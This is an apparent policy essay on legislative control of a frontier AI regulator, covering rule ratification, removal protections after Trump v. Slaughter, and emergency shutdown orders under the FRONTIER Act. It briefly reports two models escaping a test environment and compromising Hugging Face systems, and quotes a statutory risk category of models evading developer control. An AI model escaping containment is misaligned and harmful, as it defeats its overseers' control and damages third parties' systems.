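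Evidence from other states also suggests a small effect on the number of rules. Curtis, whose organisation supports Wisconsin's version, concedes that it does not appear to have reduced the overall burden of regulation, though he credits it with stopping some very costly rules. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared all 50 states and found limited evidence that review by legislators reduces new regulation. Expiry dates were the most effective device it examined. However, counting rules misses cases in which an agency weakens a rule to get it past legislators. An AI regulator would also issue so few rules that their content would matter far more than their number.

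Florida's record on delay is clearer. A manual setting workers' compensation payments was ready for ratification in 2012, but the legislature did not consider it that year or in the next two, and the department withdrew it in 2015. The state medical board held ten public hearings on what doctors could charge for copies of records, but the 2016 session ended without a vote on the board's rule. Judge Bilbrey's opinion in *Daniel R. Fernandez and Dax J. Lonetto, Sr., PLLC v. Florida Justice Association* (2017) held that the rule remained adopted but had no effect, because the statute gave legislators no deadline. In 2025 Florida changed the law to make agencies withdraw a rule if the next session does not ratify it. Companies no longer face a rule that might come into force years later, but the agency has to start again.

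The generator rules for nursing homes and assisted living facilities are the best-known use of the law. Twelve residents of a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida, died from heat after Hurricane Irma cut off its air conditioning in September 2017. On 16 September, two state agencies issued emergency rules requiring backup power in these facilities (Williams, 2018, *Florida Agencies Reissue Emergency Generator Rules Pending Ratification of Permanent Rules*). Emergency rules last 90 days, but an agency can renew them while a permanent rule awaits ratification.

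The agencies proposed permanent rules in November, and industry groups challenged them. The nursing-home agency then cut the cooled space required per resident from 50 square feet to 30 and the fuel required on site from 96 hours' supply to 72. It also offered some homes extra time to comply. The challenger withdrew on 10 January 2018, according to the law firm Akerman.

The House and Senate ratified the nursing-home rule in March. It would cost homes more than $121 million over five years, according to WLRN's *Lawmakers Sign Off On Nursing Home Generators* (2018). The rule for assisted living facilities met more resistance because it would cost about $243 million, and the chairman of the House health committee had doubts. It passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the House 108 to 1, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 7028 — Ratification of Department of Elderly Affairs Rules*. The governor signed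 both bills more than six months after the deaths, according to CBS Miami's *Gov. Scott Signs Bills Ratifying Generator Requirements*.

The main concessions on the nursing-home rule came from the legal challenge, two months before the vote, though the John Locke Foundation credits debate in the legislature with winning concessions on costly rules. The upcoming vote may have helped, since a governor who needs a bill passed has a reason to settle with the industry first.

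The emergency rules gave residents some protection in the meantime. By January, 108 nursing homes and 138 assisted living facilities had installed the equipment, according to Insurance Journal (2018). But that protection was insecure, because an administrative law judge had struck the emergency rules down and the state kept enforcing them while it appealed. The wait for permanent rules was also shorter than it might have been, because Florida's legislature meets in regular session for only 60 days a year and happened to sit early in 2018. If the deaths had come just after a session, the permanent rules would have waited most of a year for approval.

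### Does the definition of AI need a vote?

Scherer wants the legislature to ratify the agency's definition of AI because that definition fixes the agency's jurisdiction. This reasoning is sound for his own scheme. His statute doesn't define AI, so a company could not easily show a court that an overbroad agency definition broke the law. Legislators would be the only outside check on how far the agency's power reached.

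The case for ratification is weaker where the statute defines AI, as in the EU. A regulator can then interpret the definition but not replace it, and a court can check the interpretation against the text. Ratification is most useful where legislators have left a term undefined because they expect its meaning to change.

Scherer also applies his principle too narrowly. If legislators should ratify whatever sets the agency's reach, they should ratify exemptions and compute thresholds as well as the definition of AI. Exemptions determine who must obey the rules, yet his board could exempt some research from strict liability without a legislative vote. For frontier models, the compute threshold matters more than the definition, because large language models are clearly AI.

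A cost test like Florida's would not reliably catch such rules. Lowering a compute threshold might extend the rules to only three or four more companies and cost them little in the first year. Raising the threshold would save companies money, so it would rarely need a vote, even though it could exempt a dangerous model from review. The statute should therefore list the subjects on which rules need ratification. Florida has done this before. A 2008 law required agencies to write rules on renewable energy and emissions trading and submit those rules for ratification, according to the Florida Senate's *Legislative Process for Rule Ratification* (2008).

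Scherer himself makes much of the case against ratification. He doubts that a legislative vote closely tracks what the public wants, because voters choose candidates for their overall views and rarely know what a particular bill contains. Interest groups can also pull legislators away from what their constituents want. The whole chamber votes, but only the members of one committee hear the expert witnesses. Almost no voter will follow a vote on a compute threshold as closely as a company with a product at stake.

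These objections apply to some questions more than others. A legislator needs no training in machine learning to decide whether the agency should cover software that only ranks job applicants. Specialists should decide whether a particular hacking test predicts real attacks, and a legislative vote on that question would mostly reflect lobbying. A compute threshold raises both kinds of question, because choosing the number is a technical matter but the number also determines who needs the government's permission.

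### Timing a change of threshold

Suppose a licensing law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in California's frontier AI law. A developer then finds a way to train a model with the same hacking ability using a tenth of the compute. The regulator consults the public and, on 1 July 2026, completes a rule lowering the threshold to 10^25. The table shows that rule's timeline under each form.

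| Form | Earliest date of effect | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first, on Florida's calendar | March or April 2027 | The regulator must withdraw the rule; the next session opens in January 2028 |
| Approval first, under the REINS proposal | Whenever Congress approves it | The rule fails after 70 session days, probably in 2027 |
| Approval first, under the UK procedure | Probably autumn 2026, after the summer recess | The rule never takes effect |
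| Objection, under Article 97 | About 1 October 2026, or 1 January 2027 if extended | The rule takes effect |
| Override, under the Congressional Review Act | About 30 August 2026, because major rules wait 60 days | The rule stays in force |
| Expiry after 18 months unless renewed | 1 July 2026 | The rule lapses on 1 January 2028 |

Frontier developers released models much faster than this in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two months after announcing the first Mythos, and OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6 17 days later. If Anthropic kept to a two-month interval, it alone would make about four more releases before a regulator's new threshold applied on Florida's calendar, and one or two under Article 97.

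The regulator's own consultation also causes delay, and could easily take longer than three months. But no form of ratification that makes a rule wait for legislators can keep a threshold up to date with each new model. The regulator also needs a way to cover a particular model that falls below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, without changing the threshold and without a vote in the Parliament.

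### Which decisions to put to a vote

The legislature should have to approve changes to the definition of AI, and new powers such as compulsory licensing, before they take effect. Such proposals are rare, and whether to adopt them depends on how much power the public wants the agency to have. If legislators do nothing, the agency keeps its existing powers. The statute should also guarantee a vote by a fixed date, so that opponents have to defeat the proposal openly. A legislature could usually remove this guarantee by changing its own procedures, but doing so would at least be visible.

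How a threshold change is approved should depend on its direction. A rule that brings more models under review should take effect at once and expire after about 18 months unless legislators ratify it, which gives even a legislature that meets once a year a full session to act. If the rule expires, the old threshold returns. A rule that releases models from review should wait for the vote, since releasing them by mistake may be irreversible. This arrangement leans towards restriction, and a regulator could abuse it by issuing one provisional expansion after another. The statute should therefore bar the regulator from reissuing a lapsed rule without new evidence.

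The ratifying bill should be short. Florida's legislators worried that if they wrote a rule into law, only they could amend it, and that their approval might cure its legal defects and prevent challenges to it. Their template therefore ratifies the rule by number, declares that it remains an ordinary rule and preserves every right to contest it, as Miller and Rubottom explain in *Legislative Rule Ratification* (2015). Bills ratifying an AI regulator's rules should do the same, because the regulator will need to correct thresholds and definitions.

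The regulator should set testing standards, but the legislature should be able to override them. The regulator should also make decisions about particular models, and the legislature should not be able to override those. The Congressional Review Act already makes this distinction, since it lets Congress overturn rules but not orders that decide individual cases.

*Chadha* shows the danger of letting a legislature decide individual cases. A House committee reviewed 340 immigration cases and chose six people, including Chadha, whose permission to stay it wanted to cancel. The House agreed without a debate or a recorded vote, and members had not received the text of the resolution. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning, objected that the House had acted as a court without giving the six a court's protections.

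A vote on a single AI certificate would invite the same treatment, with far more money at stake. Legislators would judge confidential test results that most of them could not read, while the applicant and its competitors lobbied them over one product. Approval would also give the regulator an excuse if the model later caused harm. If the certificate had been enacted as law, officials who discovered a serious flaw might have to wait for the legislature before withdrawing the certificate.

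## Appointing and removing the regulator's leaders

If legislators let the regulator decide on individual certificates, they influence those decisions mainly through the choice of who signs the certificates. The founding statute must specify whether one person or a board runs the agency, who appoints and confirms its leaders, how long they serve, and who can dismiss them and on what grounds.

A single head can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame. A board is slower, but anyone who wants a favour has to win over several people, and a dissenting member can tell the public what went wrong. The usual American model is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

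The rule on dismissal matters most. If leaders serve "at will", the president can dismiss them without giving a reason. If they have "for-cause" protection, the president must show a failing listed in the statute. For the FTC, the listed failings are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Under that wording, the president could dismiss the head of an AI regulator for approving models without reading the test results, but not for reading the results and then refusing to approve a model made by the president's friend.

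### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court allowed Congress to protect some officials from removal. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term without alleging any misconduct. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices unanimously sided with the estate, reasoning that the FTC did not exercise executive power because it mostly helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by hearing cases.

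Congress relied on that ruling for 90 years, creating dozens of agencies whose leaders the president could dismiss only for cause. The Court began to narrow it in 2010, and in 2020 refused to extend it to an agency with a single head.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Slaughter sued to get her job back.

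In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law protecting FTC commissioners from removal without cause was unconstitutional, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot answer for officials he cannot dismiss. He identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in federal court. Congress almost certainly could not give the same protection to the leaders of a federal agency that wrote AI safety rules and refused licences under them.

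Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. This is a serious argument for AI. If an independent board approved a model that then caused a disaster, the president could disown the decision, and the board's members would never face an election. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that accountability to the president is only one of the values at stake. Congress had protected these agencies so that presidents could not use them to punish enemies and reward allies.

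Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of the dissent's concern. Congress had given agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers. Gorsuch warned that a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution begun by a third.

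The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but similar protections elsewhere are now "on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The justices left open how the ruling affects specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

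The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to keep Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while her lawsuit continues, according to Ballotpedia. But the Court justified this exception by the bank's resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which date from 1791 and 1816. The management scholar Mukunda (2026) points out in *AI has no future without credible regulation* that AI regulation has no comparable history, so a new agency would fall outside the exception.

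In the Cook case, the administration claimed to have cause but had not let Cook argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Roberts wrote that lifting the injunction would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment". A for-cause clause should therefore require notice of the charges and a hearing, and keep the official in post until a court has ruled. American states can still adopt such a clause if their own constitutions allow it, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, not governors'.

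### What remains of Scherer's board

The ruling leaves Scherer's rules for choosing the board intact. But he also wanted to shield the agency from electoral politics, and Congress can no longer do that by limiting when board members can be dismissed.

Congress would gain nothing by writing protection from removal into the statute anyway. In earlier removal cases, the Supreme Court struck down the protection and left the rest of the statute in force. If it did the same here, an AI regulator would keep its powers but lose the independence that had persuaded legislators to grant them. Legislators should decide how much power to grant on the assumption that the president can dismiss the whole board at any time.

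At-will dismissal weakens other safeguards. As Sotomayor observed, a president can get round a party-balance rule by dismissing the other party's members, and can cut short any fixed term. In August 2025, hours after the Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures, Trump dismissed its head, Erika McEntarfer, less than two years into her four-year term. A fixed term still has some value, because when it ends the president needs the Senate's consent to reappoint the official. James Madison suggested this arrangement for the Comptroller of the Treasury in 1789.

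Congress can still control how a board makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which stop a board from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes. Suppose an AI board has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to certify a model. Those three would need at least one vote from the other two. If the president dismissed the other two, the remaining three could not certify a model.

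This would be a strong check on rushed certification, but applying it to emergency orders would be a mistake, because a board without a quorum would have to leave a dangerous model running. Even for approvals, it could cause long delays. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up. A licensing board without a quorum would keep every new frontier model off the market. The Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, but it might reject a rule designed to frustrate the president's own appointees.

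Another option is to separate testing models from approving them. *Slaughter* leaves room for independent bodies that exercise no executive power, including bodies that investigate and inform Congress. A protected body of this kind could test models and report the results to legislators, while an official whom the president can dismiss makes the decision. The president could still push through an approval, but could not dismiss the testers for reporting that the model had failed. The testers would need access to the models, but if they could compel a company to hand one over, a court might decide that they were exercising executive power.

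### Impeachment

Congress can remove an executive official against the president's wishes only through impeachment. The Constitution allows it for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", and the procedure has up to five steps:

1. A member of the House introduces a resolution. The Judiciary Committee usually investigates and drafts the charges, known as articles of impeachment.
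2. The House votes on the articles. A simple majority impeaches the official, who stays in office for the time being.
3. The Senate receives the articles and can hold a trial, with members of the House acting as prosecutors. A simple majority of senators can also dismiss the charges without hearing evidence.
4. The Senate votes on each article. Conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend, and removes the official at once.
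5. The Senate may then bar the official from future federal office by a simple majority.

No party has held 67 Senate seats since 1967, so a conviction will normally need votes from the official's own side.

By the end of 2024 the House had impeached only two executive officials below the president, and the Senate had convicted neither. The first was William Belknap, the Secretary of War, whose household had received regular payments from the holder of a profitable trading post at an army fort. Belknap resigned on 2 March 1876, shortly before the House impeached him unanimously. The Senate still tried him, but the closest vote was 37 to 25 for conviction, five short of the required two-thirds. Most of those who voted to acquit thought the Senate could not try a man who had already left office.

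In 2016 some House Republicans tried to impeach John Koskinen, who ran the federal tax agency. They accused him of misleading Congress and of failing to stop his staff from destroying backup tapes that a committee had demanded. That December the House voted 342 to 72 to send the resolution to committee, which never acted on it. Koskinen served until his term ended in November 2017, although President Trump could have dismissed him sooner.

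House Republicans accused Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, of refusing to enforce immigration law and of breaching public trust. Their first attempt to impeach him failed by 214 votes to 216 on 6 February 2024, but a week later they succeeded by 214 to 213. On 17 April the Senate dismissed the two articles without a full trial, by votes of 51 to 48 and 51 to 49, on the ground that neither described a high crime or misdemeanor.

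These results slightly understate the power of impeachment, since the threat of it drove Belknap from office. But he had taken money, and the evidence was strong enough to unite the House, while evidence of a bad certification would rarely be so clear.

An official who in good faith approved a model too early to meet a deadline would have a strong defence against impeachment, particularly if Congress had set the deadline. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, George Mason proposed adding "maladministration" to the grounds for impeachment. Madison objected that such a vague term would leave officials serving at the Senate's pleasure, and Mason replaced it with "high crimes and misdemeanors". Congress would have a good case against an official who knowingly signed false test results or lied to a committee about them. Selling a certificate would also be impeachable, because the Constitution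 names bribery as a ground.

The Mayorkas impeachment does little to clarify what counts as an impeachable offence, because both chambers split almost entirely along party lines. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that judges may not review how the Senate tries an impeachment, so in practice an impeachable offence is whatever a House majority and two-thirds of the Senate treat as one. Congress probably could not impeach a private firm that certified a dangerous model, because impeachment applies only to the president, the vice president and "civil officers of the United States".

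### Removal in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission. Its head is a Commission official whom the European Parliament neither confirms nor dismisses. If members of the Parliament lose confidence in the office, their strongest measure is a motion of censure against the whole Commission.

A tenth of the Parliament's members can propose a motion, and the Parliament must wait at least three days before voting on it. The motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must also be a majority of all members. If it passes, the entire Commission must resign.

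No censure motion has ever passed. President Ursula von der Leyen's Commission survived one in July 2025 by 360 votes to 175, two in October by 378 to 179 and 383 to 133, and another in January 2026. The threat of censure has led one Commission to resign. Jacques Santer's stepped down in March 1999 because it expected to lose a censure vote after independent experts criticised it over fraud and favouritism.

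Censure is far too broad a response to an error by the AI Office. Members would have to remove every commissioner, including those for trade and farming, because one unit had let a dangerous model stay on the market. They can ask the Commission's president to remove a single commissioner, but the president can refuse. The Parliament's everyday influence comes from hearings, written questions and the budget.

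In the UK, ministers usually appoint the heads of regulators and answer to Parliament for them. Select committees, small cross-party groups of members of Parliament, question candidates for some of these posts but rarely have a veto. In 2016 the education committee declined to endorse Amanda Spielman as chief inspector of schools, and the government appointed her anyway. Committees can also summon a regulator after a failure and publish a damaging report, but they cannot dismiss anyone.

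A legal limit on dismissal may not keep a regulator's leader in office if ministers want them to leave. In January 2025 British ministers pressed Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, to step down because they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. The law allowed them to remove the chair only on grounds such as incapacity or misbehaviour, but he left without a formal dismissal. They chose Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. The law would have protected a chair who refused to leave, but he would still have needed ministers' cooperation over money and legislation.

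The head of a British AI regulator could have firmer protection from dismissal, as the head of the data protection regulator does. The Crown can remove that official only after both Houses of Parliament ask it to, which forces ministers to defend the dismissal in public.

### Who would run the FRONTIER Act's office

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the rules and license the private organisations that assess models. The bill creates this post in one line of its definitions, under which the Commerce Secretary "shall" appoint the Under Secretary. It sets no qualifications, term or limit on dismissal.

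The Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post suggests the difference is an accident of drafting. An earlier draft gave most of these duties to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing AI testing centre, and the Secretary would have appointed that director too. The earlier draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, but the July bill includes neither. Without a separate budget, the regulator's head would depend on the Secretary for money and staff as well as for the job.

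Under the July version, one cabinet member could therefore appoint the Under Secretary without a hearing and probably dismiss them without giving a reason, since the power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss. Treating the Under Secretary as an inferior officer might not allow Congress to add protection against dismissal, because the Court's most recent exception covered inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role, and the Under Secretary would make national policy. The Under Secretary could also exempt some developers from the law by raising the compute threshold, which the bill does not let them lower.

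Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, revised this arrangement in November. Her version puts an assistant secretary in charge and requires Senate confirmation. An assistant secretary usually ranks below an under secretary, but confirmation matters more than the title because it lets senators question the nominee in public about ties to AI companies, ask for a promise to testify after any serious failure, and reject anyone who seems unqualified or too close to the industry.

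However, the July bill requires three sets of rules within 180 days of enactment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and a nominee could wait that long for a confirmation vote. The deadline should run from the day the first head takes office, or the statute should let a named career official begin the work. Confirmation also wouldn't stop the president from dismissing the assistant secretary at any time afterwards.

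### Pressure on a careful regulator

At-will dismissal works well against a regulator who defies the president. If the head of an AI agency held up a critic's application out of spite, the president could replace that person the same day, whereas a for-cause rule might allow months of litigation while the application waited. But at-will dismissal offers no protection when the president wants the critic punished or a friend's model approved.

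The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in July 2025, and the White House dismissed her in August. In September, she told a Senate committee that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had demanded that she commit in advance to approving an advisory panel's vaccine recommendations, whatever the evidence. Kennedy denied it. Her testimony put her account on the public record but did not get her reinstated. The head of an AI regulator could face the same demand over a model that the White House wanted released.

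Presidents can also gain control without dismissing anyone. Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July 2026 after three months, giving no reason (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). A vacancy helps a president who wants influence because it leaves the Senate with no leader to question.

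Staff could also lose their protection from dismissal. In February 2026 the government completed a policy that would let it remove that protection from about 50,000 career employees in posts that influence policy. Opponents are challenging the policy in court. Mukunda warns that an expert could be fired for reporting that a favoured company's model is unsafe. Quorum rules, Senate confirmation and independent testing all remain available, so he goes too far in concluding that *Slaughter* makes a non-partisan expert agency "functionally impossible". But none of these measures protects a leader's job, and leaders will find it harder to say no if they expect to be fired for it.

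Congress can at least make it politically harder to dismiss a regulator. The statute should require the president to send Congress written reasons soon after a dismissal, along with a list of the applications then under review. A requirement to give advance notice would be easier to challenge in court after *Slaughter*, and presidents may ignore it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, without the 30 days' notice that the law required. A judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

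## Limiting emergency orders that stop a model

The president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue an order that takes a frontier model offline as soon as the developer receives it. Emergency powers like this are the hardest to check. If someone is using a model to attack hospital networks, a month of hearings would come too late to protect patients. But a developer that loses its main product loses its income the same day, and it still has to pay for staff and computing. Its customers may switch to a competitor before a judge reviews the order, and winning in court won't bring them back.

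Legislators can't remove this conflict, but they can decide how long an order based on little evidence can last, who has to justify it, and how soon someone outside the department reviews it.

### Which developers an order can reach

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shaped debate on the bill. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee session on the bill in September, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

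The bill sorts AI developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers in that tier must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess them continuously.

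The Secretary can issue an emergency order against a developer in any tier, but has fewer sources of warning about smaller developers. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Smaller developers don't have to retain an IVO, so the Secretary depends mostly on the reports they send to the Under Secretary for AI Security.

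An emergency order generally can't stop a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however good the model is at hacking. The main exception is that an order against one model also covers modified versions of it, and any later model trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary says otherwise. Without that rule, a developer could fine-tune a banned model and release it under a new name.

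### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

Under section 8, the Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must do one of these things:

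- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes information, but only if people can find it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic's main defence in June, that eight other models could write the same exploit as Fable, would not fit that exclusion. The defence might still help under the weapons clause, because assistance that several models on the market already give is arguably "publicly available".

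The word "imminent" limits the emergency power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which covers a present risk of a disaster that may be years away. Almost any risk that officials can foresee is already present. A judge might still require the harm to be close, since Congress presumably meant "imminent" to add something, but the drafters should not rely on that. They could require a real likelihood of serious harm before the ordinary procedure could finish, which is the reason for having an emergency power.

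### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary decides the danger is too imminent to wait. In that case the Secretary must explain why in writing and serve the explanation with the order. The developer then promptly gets its chance to fix the problem.

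A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. It ends earlier if the Secretary replaces it with a final order, or if seven days pass after the Secretary rules on the developer's request for a hearing. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

A final order requires a written finding that gives the factual basis and the main reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

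If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using those methods must accompany the finding. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. This creates an incentive not to publish. The statute should require the Secretary to publish the methods by a fixed date.

Every order, provisional or final, must describe the dangerous conduct with reasonable particularity, state what the developer must stop doing and by when, and set the criteria for lifting the order. If a repair would remove the danger, the order must describe that repair. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria or the risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Anthropic had nothing like this in June, when it had to negotiate over conditions that no published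 rule contained.

An order can also cover only certain users, uses or channels of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. Narrow orders do less damage, but only if the developer can carry them out. In June, Anthropic could not apply a limit to foreign nationals alone, so the limit became a shutdown for everyone. Before restricting only some users, the Secretary should have to ask whether the developer can separate them from the rest.

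### The hearing and the route to court

The developer has ten days from receiving a provisional order to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. That standard may be right for the first weeks of an emergency, but it is probably lower than a developer would expect when told that the government bears the burden.

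The Secretary also issues the order, chooses the hearing officer and makes the final ruling. The text allows a final order once the Secretary "has rendered" a ruling and does not require that ruling to favor the government, though a final order after a loss would be hard to defend in court. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The Senate confirmation in Trahan's November version would add little protection if the Secretary still made the final decision.

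Subsection (k) bars every court from reviewing or pausing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The only exception is for a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court for the District of Columbia, and has 30 days from judgment to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit and move as fast as it can, but it has no deadline for ruling.

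The judge may overturn a final order that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, the usual test for agency decisions. Courts can normally suspend a government order during a lawsuit if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm, but under the bill the court may suspend a final order "only if" it determines that the order is unlawful. Taken literally, this means the developer has to win before it can get temporary relief. Under another paragraph, a lawsuit does not pause the order "unless the district court orders otherwise", which suggests that the drafters expected judges to have some discretion. Because temporary relief may be the only relief that matters to a small company, the drafters should make that discretion explicit.

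A developer also can't challenge the order by violating it, because a court deciding on penalties may not re-examine a final order's validity. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

### A contested order, day by day

Suppose Larkspur, a fictional developer at the bottom of the "large" tier, sells one frontier model. On day 0, the Secretary serves a provisional order without notice, claiming that the model could run a cyberattack on power grids unaided. Larkspur contests the order, and both sides use all the time they are allowed.

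| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larkspur receives the order and takes the model offline |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send four congressional committees the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Larkspur requests a hearing, on the last day allowed |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule; the Secretary upholds the order |
| 45 | The provisional order is about to lapse, so the Secretary issues a final order; Larkspur sues the same day |
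| 55 | Last day for the court to set a schedule |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews again |

Larkspur therefore waits 45 days before a court can consider anything except a constitutional claim. It could shorten the wait by about a week by asking for the hearing on day 1. The Secretary would then have to rule by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse on day 38 if there were no final order. Skipping the hearing might be even faster, since the Secretary could issue a final order as early as day 11. But the Secretary could also wait until day 45, and Larkspur would have given up its right to see the evidence at a hearing.

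The model can stay offline for much longer than 45 days before a court rules. If the judge takes two months, the ruling on Larkspur's case comes on day 105. If the judge takes longer, the Secretary can keep renewing the order, and the bill sets no outer limit. A company that has spent $1 billion over 36 months has spent about $900,000 a day. At that rate, Larkspur would have spent about $41 million by day 45 and $123 million by day 135, with no revenue from its only model and with investors aware of the order.

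The worst case for oversight is a provisional order that never becomes final. The Secretary could stop a model for 44 days and never issue a final order, and no court could ever decide whether the evidence had been adequate. A section 8 order as short as the June export controls would have ended before a court could hear an ordinary challenge from Anthropic.

The ban on repeat orders has the same weakness. If the Secretary issued a second provisional order on day 46 and asserted that the facts were new, Larkspur would want a judge to check that assertion. Subsection (l) lets a developer sue over a restriction that does not follow section 8, which ought to cover an illegal repeat. But subsection (k) removes the courts' jurisdiction over provisional orders except for constitutional claims. The government probably has the better argument under subsection (k). If it prevailed, a determined Secretary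 could issue one provisional order after another without a judge checking whether the facts were new.

Congress should let the district court hear a narrow challenge to a provisional order within about two weeks. The judge would decide only whether the Secretary had some real evidence, a defensible reason for skipping notice, and, if the order repeated an earlier one, new facts. The model would stay offline until the judge ruled. If the danger is real, this adds little work for the government, since it has to assemble the same evidence for the hearing anyway.

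### The AI Kill Switch Act and the November proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives the same week, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. The two bills differ on nearly every check on that power.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the director of CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
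| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million of computing; at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None |
| Appeal inside government | Hearing, with a ruling within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours; five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal |
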